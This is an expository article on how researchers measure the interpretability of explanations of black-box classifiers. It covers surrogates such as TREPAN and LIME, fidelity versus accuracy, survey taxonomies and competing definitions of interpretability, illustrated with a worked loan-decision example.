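# Measuring the interpretability of black-box explanations, including explanation size

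## Black boxes, explanations and a worked example

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly how easily a person can understand a model or an explanation of it, though researchers dispute what the word covers. Many models now make predictions about people (who will repay a loan, who has a disease) in ways that nobody can follow, and many methods produce explanations of those predictions. Two methods will often explain the same model differently. Choosing between their explanations requires a way to measure which is easier to understand, and the usual measure is size. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) found that researchers had written very little about how to measure interpretability and generally made a rough estimate from the size of the model.

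### Classifiers and black boxes

Most of the models in question are classifiers, which are functions that take the features of a case and return a class. A feature (called an "attribute" in some papers) is one measured property of the case. A bank's classifier might take three features, an applicant's income, debt and repayment history, and return "grant" or "refuse". If $x$ is the list of one applicant's feature values, then $b(x)$ is the class that the classifier $b$ returns. Usually a learning algorithm builds the classifier from past cases whose correct classes are already known.

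The function in that definition can be anything from a few lines that a clerk could apply by hand to a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A function can meet one condition without the other. COMPAS, a score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to judge the risk of a new arrest, is a trade secret, but Rudin infers from its documentation that outsiders could understand it if they were allowed to see it. A large neural network can be too complicated to understand even when its owner publishes every number in it.

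People who cannot inspect a model's internals can often still query it by submitting inputs and recording the outputs. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that much of the work on explanation assumes only this access.

### The forms an explanation takes

An explainer is a method that produces explanations, and an explanation is whatever it hands to a person. A handful of forms recur.

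A decision tree is a hierarchy of tests. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) call the tree's elements nodes, the starting node the root, and the end nodes leaves. The leaves hold the classes. To classify a case, a reader starts at the root, answers the test there and takes the matching branch, then does the same at each node until reaching a leaf. Each case follows exactly one route, called a path.

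An if-then rule assigns a class when all its conditions hold, for example "if the applicant has a past default and debts above 10, refuse." Each path through a tree from top to bottom is such a rule. *ReasonX* (2026), a system for reasoning about explanations, uses the rule on the path a case follows to explain the tree's prediction for that case.

A single rule covers only some cases, so a rule-based model needs several rules and a way to combine them. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) defines an ordered rule list, in which the first rule whose conditions hold decides the case and a default decides any case that no rule covers. Its example predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. The first rule predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20. If that rule doesn't apply, the second predicts yes for people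 aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. If neither applies, the third predicts yes for anyone with more than three prior offences. The default prediction for everyone else is no.

*Interpretable Decision Sets*, by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, defines an unordered rule set as a collection of rules that each apply regardless of the rest, with no "otherwise" between them. A default class handles cases that no rule covers, and a tie-break handles cases that several rules cover. Readers can therefore consider one rule at a time, whereas a rule in an ordered list applies only when none of the rules above it do.

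Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, doubt that each rule in most rule sets can be understood on its own. In their example, one rule gives flights in winter snow a 0.72 chance of delay, and another gives evening departures from large hubs a 0.35 chance. Both rules apply to a flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 on 20 December in snowfall. If the tie-break ranks the snow rule higher, the hub rule holds only when no higher-ranked rule applies, but its text doesn't include that condition. The objection concerns a minority of cases, but not a negligible one, since the default or the tie-break decided between 14% and 22% of cases in the experiments of Lakkaraju and colleagues.

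A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and either compares the total with a threshold or converts it into a probability. Rudin gives an example, again for re-arrest, in which the weights are whole numbers of points. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and various kinds of prior arrest add more. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 1 to a risk of 50.0%.

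Feature attribution looks similar on paper, since it too is a list of features with numbers beside them, but the numbers belong to one prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe a class of methods that give each feature $i$ an effect $\phi_i$, such that the effects and a baseline $\phi_0$ add up to the model's output for the case, or close to it. When the model is linear and the features are independent of one another, the effect of a feature in their method is its weight times its distance from the average:

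$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$$

Suppose a bank's score adds 2 points per thousand of income and subtracts 3 per thousand of debt, and the average applicant has an income of 35 thousand and debts of 8 thousand. For someone with an income of 40 thousand and debts of 5 thousand, income contributes 2 × (40 − 35) = 10 points relative to the average applicant, and debt contributes −3 × (5 − 8) = 9. Debt has a negative weight in the model but a positive attribution for this person, whose debts are below average. A reader who confuses weights with attributions could wrongly conclude that more debt raises the score.

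### Readable models and surrogates

If a bank uses a decision tree to decide on loans, anyone who reads the tree can see how the decisions are made. The bank could instead use a neural network and show its customers a tree trained to imitate the network. This tree would be a surrogate, which *Annexe 3* of the guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes as a simpler model, often a tree or a rule list, built from the dataset and the predictions of an opaque system.

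*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, an early method of this sort. TREPAN grows a decision tree in more or less the ordinary way, except that the class of every training case comes from the network rather than the recorded outcomes. Because the network can classify any number of cases, the algorithm can also invent new ones and have the network label them. Ordinary tree learners run short of data near the bottom of the tree, but with these extra cases TREPAN considered at least 1,000 before choosing each test.

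In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 clinical models from queries alone, with a median of 12 tool calls per run. By one common measure of agreement, its surrogate matched the clinical model more closely than an analyst's did in 28 of the 32 cases. It did worst on neural networks, although the researchers had expected it to do worst on trees.

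Rudin objects to explaining black boxes with surrogate models when the stakes are high. She argues that a surrogate cannot match the black box perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are. Even close agreement does not show that the two models use the same features. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

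The claim that surrogates must be imperfect is too strong. Vidal and Ferry count compressing models without changing their behaviour among recent advances, and the loan trees below are a small example of two different models with identical outputs. Rudin's practical advice still holds: if the owner of a black box has found a readable model that behaves identically, they should use the readable one. Outsiders can't replace a secret model, so a surrogate may be the best explanation they can get.

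Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the whole model, while a local one describes a single prediction. A full tree can serve as a global explanation, and a single path through it as a local one. Some surrogates are designed to be local. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case being explained and queries the black box on each. It then fits a linear model with few features to the black box's outputs, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. For a patient whom a model labels as having flu, the result might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the label and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. That list describes the model's behaviour around this patient and may be badly wrong for another.

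### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate invites comparison with two things, the truth and the black box. Accuracy is agreement with the truth. Fidelity is agreement with the black box. Take $n$ test cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with right answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and write $b$ for the black box and $c$ for the surrogate. Then

$$\text{accuracy}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) = y_i] \qquad\qquad \text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) = b(x_i)]$$

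where $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if not.

Here are ten past borrowers. The bank knows which of them repaid, so it knows whether it should have granted (G) or refused (R) each loan.

| Borrower | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | G | G | G | G | G | G | R | R | R | R |
| Black box | G | G | G | G | G | R | R | R | R | G |
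| Surrogate | R | G | G | G | G | R | R | R | R | G |

The black box errs on borrowers 6 and 10, so its accuracy is 8/10. The surrogate repeats both errors and adds one on borrower 1, so its accuracy is 7/10 and its fidelity is 9/10. If it had instead disagreed with the black box only on borrower 10, its fidelity would still be 9/10, but its accuracy would be 9/10, higher than the black box's. With only two classes, every disagreement with the black box either introduces an error or corrects one, and fidelity falls by the same amount in both cases.

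In practice, a surrogate can match its black box more often or less often than it matches the truth. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree that Craven and Shavlik extracted from a network matched the network's predictions on 94.1% of test cases and the truth on 81.8%. In recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the tree matched the truth slightly more often (87.6%) than it matched the network (85.7%). Their extracted trees were also more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data, whose accuracy on heart disease was 71.0%.

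Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found the reverse for medical insurance costs. The outputs are numbers, so the measure is $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than guessing the average. A linear surrogate matched a neural network with an $R^2$ of 0.92 but predicted the true costs with an $R^2$ of only 0.67, while a plain linear model fitted without using the network reached 0.78. A high fidelity score therefore does not show that a surrogate predicts well.

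Papers also differ in how they compute fidelity when the outputs are numbers. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses $R^2$ on cases near the one being explained. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root mean squared error, which gives a typical size of the gap between the black box's output and the explanation's, so lower is better. For classifiers, the share of cases where the two outputs agree is enough.

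### Two loan trees and a rule list

The example that follows is small enough to check by hand. A bank decides on loans from an applicant's income, debt (both in thousands) and record of past default. Loan tree A reads:

```
Income below 30?
├─ yes: Past default?
│       ├─ yes: refuse
│       └─ no:  Debt above 10?
│               ├─ yes: refuse
│               └─ no:  grant
└─ no:  Past default?
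        ├─ yes: refuse
        └─ no:  Income below 50?
                ├─ no:  grant
                └─ yes: Debt above 10?
                        ├─ yes: refuse
                        └─ no:  grant
```

Loan tree B reads:

```
Past default?
├─ yes: refuse
└─ no:  Income below 50?
        ├─ no:  grant
        └─ yes: Debt above 10?
                ├─ yes: refuse
                └─ no:  grant
```

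The trees compute the same function. Tree A refuses applicants with a past default on either side of the root. Applicants without one go to the same debt test whether their income is below 30 or from 30 up to 50, and they get a loan if it is 50 or more. Tree B sends everyone below 50 straight to the debt test.

The function also fits in a rule list:

```
if past default, refuse
else if income is 50 or more, grant
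else if debt is above 10, refuse
else grant
```

The order of the rules affects the list's decisions. If the income rule moved to the top, a high earner with a past default would get a loan that both trees refuse. The list can reproduce the trees because, as Angelino and colleagues note, every rule list is a decision tree and every decision tree has an equivalent rule list.

Tree A, tree B and the rule list all grant the loan to an applicant with an income of 40, no past default and debts of 5. In tree A, the applicant's path runs through income not below 30, no past default, income below 50 and debt not above 10. The path in tree B is the same without the first condition. In the rule list, none of the stated conditions holds, so the closing "else" applies.

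The two trees and the list also agree on every other applicant. They therefore have the same accuracy whatever the true outcomes are, and they would have the same fidelity as surrogates for any black box. Is one of them still more interpretable than the others, and by what measure?

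## How surveys sort the methods for explaining black boxes

The two loan trees and the rule list are similar kinds of explanation, but a bank could also explain its decisions with a list of weights, a plot or the record of a similar applicant. Anyone comparing explanations has to know how these kinds relate, and surveys of the field classify them. Guidotti and colleagues sort methods first by the problem each one solves, of which they define four.

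### Four problems

Three of the problems start from an existing black box $b$, and the fourth starts from data alone. In the table, $D$ is a dataset of cases with their classes, and $c$ is a comprehensible predictor (a model that people can follow). Subscripts $g$ and $l$ stand for global and local.

| Problem | What goes in | What comes out | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | $b$ and $D$ | A predictor $c_g$ and a set of explanations $E$ derived from it | $c_g$ imitates $b$, and people can understand its whole logic from $E$ | TREPAN |
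| Outcome explanation | $b$, $D$ and one case $x$ | A predictor $c_l$ and an explanation $e$ of the prediction for $x$ | $c_l$ imitates $b$, and people can understand $e$ | LIME |
| Inspection | $b$ and $D$ | A visual representation $v$ | $v$ helps people understand how $b$ works, or why it returns some predictions more often than others | Partial dependence plot |
| Transparent design | $D$ | A predictor $c$ and explanations derived from it | People can understand $c$ itself, as a whole or one prediction at a time | Rule list |

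The definitions separate the predictor from the explanation a person reads. Another function, the explanator, turns the predictor into explanations. For loan tree B, one explanator could draw the whole tree and another could print only the path an applicant follows. The definitions set no minimum fidelity for $c$ to count as imitating $b$, and they include no test of whether people understand the explanations.

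TREPAN, the method by which Craven and Shavlik imitate a neural network with a tree, solves the model explanation problem. It grows the tree wherever it has the most fidelity to gain. For each node $n$ that it might split, it computes

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 40% of cases and agrees on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives 10% and agrees on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first.

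The extra cases that TREPAN generates to choose a node's test must satisfy every test on the path to that node. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so some generated cases may combine values that rarely occur together. The node's test may require at least $m$ of $n$ conditions, for example at least two of low income, past default and high debt. A node remains a leaf if, with high probability, nearly all its cases belong to one class. Users can also cap the number of internal nodes (those that hold a test) to keep the tree comprehensible. Craven and Shavlik set the cap at 15.

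LIME solves the outcome explanation problem. From a family of simple models, it looks for the model $c$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(b(z) - c(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(c)$$

The sum runs over altered copies $z$ of the case $x$. Here $b(z)$ is the probability that the black box gives to the class in question, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as $z$ moves away from $x$. The last term, $\Omega(c)$, penalizes complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring by depth for a tree and by the number of non-zero weights for a linear model. For their linear explanations of texts and images, they make the penalty infinite above $K$ features, so no explanation can use more than $K$. The problem is too hard to solve exactly, so LIME first selects $K$ features with Lasso, a regression method that drives many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

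The simple model can use different features from the black box. For text, LIME's features are the presence or absence of particular words, even if the black box works on a numerical encoding that nobody can read. LIME also departs slightly from the definition it illustrates, because it fits a new $c_l$ for every case $x$. In the definition, $c_l$ comes from $b$ and $D$ alone, and $x$ is used only when the explanator produces $e$.

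Inspection produces no predictor at all. A partial dependence plot shows how the black box's average output changes with one feature. To draw one for debt, an analyst sets every applicant's debt to the same value, leaves their other features alone, averages the outputs, and repeats the exercise for other values. Suppose the black box is the function that loan trees A and B compute, with 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal:

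| Applicant | Income | Past default | Output with debt at 10 or less | Output with debt above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 45 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The plot is flat at 0.75 until debt passes 10, then drops to 0.25. It hides that debt makes no difference to applicants 3 and 4. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle et al., 2021) describes a variant that would show this by drawing one line per case. It also warns that partial dependence plots assume the plotted feature is uncorrelated with the others, which is unusual in practice. Because a plot doesn't classify new applicants, nobody can compute its fidelity as the share of its outputs that match the black box's.

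Rule lists belong to transparent design when an algorithm learns them directly from past cases, as in the re-arrest example of Angelino and colleagues. Guidotti and colleagues include the falling rule list, which orders its rules by the probability of a given outcome, so the highest-risk groups come first. These lists don't imitate a black box, so fidelity doesn't apply and the list itself has to be accurate.

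### Explanators, black boxes and data

Guidotti and colleagues classify each method on three further axes: the type of explanator, the type of black box and the type of data. They list eight explanators:

- decision trees
- decision rules
- feature importance, a set of features with weights
- saliency masks, which highlight the parts of an image or text that led to the prediction
- sensitivity analysis, which relates uncertainty in the inputs to uncertainty in the output
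- partial dependence plots
- prototypes, which are examples that represent a group of similar cases
- neuron activation, which shows the parts of a network that respond to a given input

The black boxes are neural networks, deep neural networks, support vector machines (which separate classes with a boundary set by a few critical training cases) and tree ensembles (which combine the predictions of many trees). Agnostic methods work on any of these. The data are tables, images or text.

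The survey's summary table contains 54 methods. Of these, 22 explain whole models, 13 inspect them, 12 design transparent models and only 7 explain single outcomes, though Guidotti and colleagues noted that such local explanation was becoming the most studied category. They also marked which methods only query the black box. Several methods that their designers presented as explaining neural networks use nothing specific to neural networks.

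### Later schemes

Three authors of the 2018 survey also worked on its successor. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, group explainers by the type of explanation they return, separately for tables, images and text. They add types that the earlier list lacked, notably the counterfactual, an example similar to the case in question that gets a different prediction. They then label each explainer on three distinctions:

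- intrinsic or post hoc: whether the deciding model is itself transparent, or a separate method explains it afterwards
- global or local
- model-agnostic or model-specific: whether the explainer works on any black box or only on one type

These distinctions are still standard. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses all three and adds explanation type as a fourth. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats the three as independent axes, but finds that most methods for analysing tissue images are post hoc, model-specific and local. Because most of these methods share the same three labels, the labels are of little use to a pathologist choosing between two methods. Some surveys now divide a single type of explanation more finely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) splits feature attribution into four families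 and tabulates which mathematical axioms each method satisfies.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) concentrates on deep networks and sorts methods by what the explanation is about. Explanations of processing address why a particular input leads to a particular output. Explanations of representation address what information the network holds, such as what a given layer or neuron responds to. Explanation-producing systems are networks designed to be easier to explain, such as one that writes a "because" sentence to go with its answer.

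This scheme is deliberately coarser. It groups linear surrogates such as LIME with tree surrogates such as TREPAN as explanations of processing, although LIME is local and TREPAN is global. But Gilpin and colleagues also suggest how to evaluate each group. They would judge a surrogate by how closely it matches the original model, an account of a layer by how well that layer works for another task, and an explanation-producing system by human evaluation or by whether it exposes biases.

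Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sort metrics instead of methods, and cover only metrics that need no human subjects. A keyword search would miss most of these metrics, because papers usually introduce them alongside a new explainer and name them inconsistently. The team therefore searched three databases for existing reviews, added papers found by other means, and followed the references back to the papers that had introduced each metric. They reviewed 1,459 articles, screened 866 in full and kept 362. These contain more than 400 metrics, many of them near-duplicates, which the team merged into 41 groups.

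They place each group on three axes. The explanation type can be feature attribution, concept explanation (in terms of things like stripes rather than pixels), example, white-box surrogate or natural-language text. Context, the second axis, has five levels: some metrics need only the explanation and the input, others need to observe the model, alter its inputs or alter the model itself, and a few need specially prepared data or models. The last axis is the quality that the metric is meant to capture:

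| Quality | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Parsimony | Stays concise |
| Plausibility | Fits human expectations |
| Coverage | Exists for every case |
| Fidelity | Reflects the model's true reasoning |
| Continuity | Stays similar for similar cases |
| Consistency | Comes out the same on repeated runs |
| Efficiency | Takes little time to compute |

Fidelity here covers more than the share of matching outputs, and 18 of the 41 groups target it directly, more than any other property. Explanation size is one group, under parsimony. The survey excluded papers that only used an existing metric, so these counts show what researchers have proposed, not which measures they use most.

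Dembinsky and colleagues also drop two of Bodria's three distinctions, global versus local and intrinsic versus post hoc, because most metrics apply to both sides of each. Many of the usual distinctions between explainers therefore have little bearing on how to evaluate their output.

### Hard cases

The table shows where three methods fall.

| Method | Guidotti and colleagues | Bodria and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
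|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Model explanation; decision tree | Post hoc, global, model-specific; rules | Processing | White-box surrogate |
| LIME | Outcome explanation; feature importance | Post hoc, local, model-agnostic; feature importance | Processing | White-box surrogate and feature attribution |
| Decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues | Transparent design; rules | Intrinsic, global and local, model-specific; rules | Outside its focus on deep networks | Outside its focus on black boxes |

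Bodria and colleagues label TREPAN model-specific, meaning that it can explain only one type of black box. This seems wrong, because Craven and Shavlik wrote that TREPAN only queries the network and could equally extract trees from other opaque models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. The 2018 survey had marked it as general. The later label describes only the models TREPAN was designed to explain.

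Decision trees are the hardest form to classify because they appear in nearly every category. In the 2018 survey's table, a tree is the explanator for a model explanation method (TREPAN), an inspection method (TreeView, which approximates a deep network) and a transparent design (OT-SpAMs, which puts a small additive model at each leaf). The survey also gives a path through a tree as an example of an outcome explanation. Tree B is intrinsic if the bank uses it to make decisions, and post hoc if it is a surrogate.

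*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) excludes trees and rules used as the predictor but includes those used as surrogates. This is reasonable in a review of post hoc methods, but the reader has to work through the same tree or rules in either case.

A rule taken from one applicant's path through tree B is hard to classify as global or local, because the model is global and the explanation is local. In LORE, a method that Bodria and colleagues describe, the tree is local too. LORE generates cases similar to the one being explained, labels them with the black box and trains a tree on them. The user sees the rule from the case's own path and rules from the tree that lead to a different class. Their survey lists LORE as a rule-based explainer, although it gets its rules from a tree. The 2018 definitions handle such cases better than the single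 labels do, because they separate the predictor from the explanator.

Those second rules are counterfactuals, which surveys classify in different ways. The 2018 list of explanators has no entry for them. That survey did include a method that recommends how to change a case so that a tree ensemble's prediction turns from negative to positive, but it classified the method under model explanation and feature importance. Bodria and colleagues make counterfactuals a separate type, while Dembinsky and colleagues put them with prototypes in the category of examples.

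A plain tree also contains counterfactuals. Islam and colleagues point out that a reader can see what to change from the cut-off in a tree's test, and they suggest that reaching it will reverse the prediction. This is true of only some cut-offs. Loan tree A refuses an applicant with an income of 40, no past default and debts of 12. Either raising the income to 50 or cutting the debts to 10 would reverse the decision, but crossing the other income cut-off, at 30, would change nothing. For an applicant with a past default, no change in income or debt would help. The reader has to search the tree for this information, whereas a counterfactual explainer would give the answer directly.

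### Kinds without a ranking

None of these schemes ranks the kinds by how easy they are to understand. Loan trees A and B get identical labels in all of them, although some applicants get an extra question in A that never affects the outcome. Under Bodria's scheme, even the rule list gets the same labels as the trees. Guidotti and colleagues found little work on measuring interpretability and no agreement on what an explanation is.

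The metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues collected fill only part of this gap. By their count, 15 of the 41 groups apply to all five explanation types or could be adapted to them, while 19 apply to only one type, so most cannot be used to compare, say, a tree with a text. Few have a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues also hold that automatic scores cannot replace human judgement of whether an explanation is accessible or helpful. Without a ranking, people choose methods on other grounds. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey of 43 respondents, 46.5% of whom gave a method's popularity as a reason for using it.

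An obvious way to rank explanations is to time people as they work through them. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared how quickly people answered questions with each format. Lakkaraju and colleagues later reported that people answered questions about their decision sets faster than about a competing rule-based model. Guidotti and colleagues list these decision sets in their 2018 survey, so they went too far when they wrote that none of the works they reviewed had run real experiments on the time needed to understand an explanation.

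Tests of any kind with people are still uncommon. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 used terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only titles and abstracts and would have missed human studies described elsewhere in a paper. They cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had evaluated with users, but respond that even a tenfold undercount would raise their own figure to only 7%. They did not separately count the studies that timed participants.

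## What "interpretability" is taken to mean

Before researchers can test whether people understand an explanation, they have to decide what understanding should enable people to do. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that they meant several different things by it. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. At least five definitions are in use, and they disagree about models as simple as these:

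- a decision tree of 5,000 nodes, with a familiar feature in every test
- a linear model with 1,000 non-zero weights
- a short formula in variables that mean nothing to the reader, such as "if v17 is above 0.3 and v4 is below 2, refuse"
- a rule with 20 conditions, all of them familiar to any doctor

### Neighbouring words

Many papers use interpretability, transparency, comprehensibility and explainability interchangeably, although the words can mean different things. Transparency usually means access to a model's workings. Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, counts a system as transparent if people can access its algorithm and retrace the operations that produced an output. A fully published neural network meets that condition, even though nobody can follow it. Comprehensibility is whether a person can follow what they see. Explainability is whether some method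 can produce an explanation, perhaps from outside the model. *NEWRON* (2021) attributes a similar distinction to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), in which interpretability is a passive feature of a model and explainability is an active one that covers anything done to detail the model's inner workings.

Few papers keep to these distinctions. Guidotti and colleagues treat interpretability and comprehensibility as synonyms. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) collects a dozen definitions from the literature. One defines explanation as the degree to which a person can understand the reasons behind a decision, and another defines interpretation in nearly the same words.

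Whether a model counts as interpretable can depend on how terms are defined. Porcedda gives every fully transparent system maximum interpretability and treats a support vector machine as fully transparent, whereas Guidotti and colleagues list support vector machines among the black boxes.

### Understandable terms

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. Guidotti and colleagues adopted almost the same definition in their 2018 survey and noted that it assumes the terms of an explanation need no further explanation, which rules out the formula in v17 and v4. In their 2025 paper on interpretable models, Guidotti and colleagues made this an explicit requirement by saying that every feature must stand for a concept already clear to the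 user.

The definition doesn't specify who the human is. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose describing explanations in "cognitive chunks", the basic units that a person handles, which they expect to depend on expertise. A doctor might find the rule interpretable when a patient doesn't, because the doctor can group several of its 20 conditions under one diagnosis, while the patient has to keep track of each separately. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

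Porcedda objects that the definition is circular because it relies on the notion of explaining, which Doshi-Velez and Kim admit they cannot formally define. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but they intend experiments to supply the working definitions. Under their definition, researchers can measure how well people perform a task when given an explanation. Its weakness is that it can't be used to judge an explanation before someone runs the experiment. For example, it doesn't settle whether the 5,000-node tree is understandable as a whole, even though all of the tree's terms are.

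### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three things that people mean when they call a model transparent:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning algorithm. For linear models, for example, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution.

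"Reasonable time" is subjective, but Lipton argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that no family of models is intrinsically interpretable. Linear models, rule lists and trees all become impossible to work through when large enough, and a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly argues that even if each rule is simple, nobody can work out a decision in their head from a very large number of them. Lipton therefore asks anyone making a claim about interpretability to state which definition they are using. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does so for its trees, limiting their depth to keep them simulatable.

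Simulatability is ambiguous for the 5,000-node tree. A balanced binary tree of that size has about 2,500 leaves, so a reader reaches any one of them after 11 or 12 tests. Tracing one applicant takes a minute or so, but nobody can contemplate the whole tree at once. Lipton suggests separating two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. The distinction matters little for the linear model, because a prediction can use all 1,000 weights.

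Decomposability gives different results. The formula in v17 and v4 fails because its inputs are anonymous, although anyone could apply it in seconds. The linear model passes if its features are familiar, but Lipton warns against trusting individual weights too much. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.

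Later papers have changed the scheme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* treats the three senses as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's own definitions, the formula is a counterexample. The meaning of algorithmic transparency has also shifted from how a model is trained to how it is used. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* gives the example of a classifier that copies the class of the most similar past case, which counts as algorithmically transparent because the procedure is clear.

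*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that no set protocol exists for measuring simulatability or decomposability. Its survey tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how a formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. People can answer both kinds of question about a formula without knowing what a variable such as v17 stands for, so neither test covers Lipton's requirement that the inputs make sense.

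### Interpretation by the reader

Palacio and colleagues distinguish the thing being explained, the process of explaining it and the output of that process. They define interpretation as assigning meaning to an explanation. Suppose a method scores each pixel of a photograph by its influence on the label "chicken". The scores are the output. If the beak has high scores, a reader might conclude that the network has detected the beak and relates it to chickens. That conclusion is an interpretation. It requires agreement on what the symbols mean, such as which colour marks a high score, and it must be simple enough for the reader to grasp. Dembinsky and colleagues adopt these terms in their review of metrics and add that an explanation's success depends on the reader's mental model.

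On this view, interpretability depends on the reader as well as the explanation, so an engineer who constructed v17 and v4 may find the formula clear. Palacio and colleagues assign automatic metrics mainly to explanations, which are data structures that a program can examine, and consider experiments with people better suited to interpretations. For example, a program can count the conditions in the medical rule, but finding out what readers take the rule to mean requires a test with readers.

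A reader can also give an explanation a meaning that is coherent but wrong. Palacio and colleagues regard interpretations as valid as long as their statements cohere, which seems too lenient. ProPublica's interpretation of its linear model of COMPAS was coherent, but it was wrong about COMPAS if Rudin is right that the score doesn't depend on race. Dembinsky and colleagues note that someone who sees an unexpected heatmap cannot tell whether the model is flawed or the heatmap method has failed. They therefore want researchers to test comprehensibility with people and to use separate technical checks of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

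### Succinct explanations

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, accept that interpretability is subjective and has no rigorous definition. They adopt a working definition that a computer can apply, which relates interpretability to how succinct a model's explanations are.

The usual explanation of a tree's prediction is the path that the case follows. Izza and colleagues compare this path with a sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and that no longer does so if any value is removed. In loan tree A, the applicant with an income of 40, no past default and debts of 5 goes through four tests, but having no past default and debts of 5 guarantees the loan at any income. Izza and colleagues prove that a path can be arbitrarily longer than a sufficient reason,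 and conclude that trees are not interpretable if interpretability means succinct explanations. *No silver bullet* (2023) extends the argument to decision lists.

The trees and the rule list differ in succinctness only if the explanation is the path or the rule that the reader sees. Their sufficient reasons are identical, because these depend only on which applicants get loans. Tree A also remains simulatable by Lipton's definition, since an unnecessary test takes the reader only a few more seconds.

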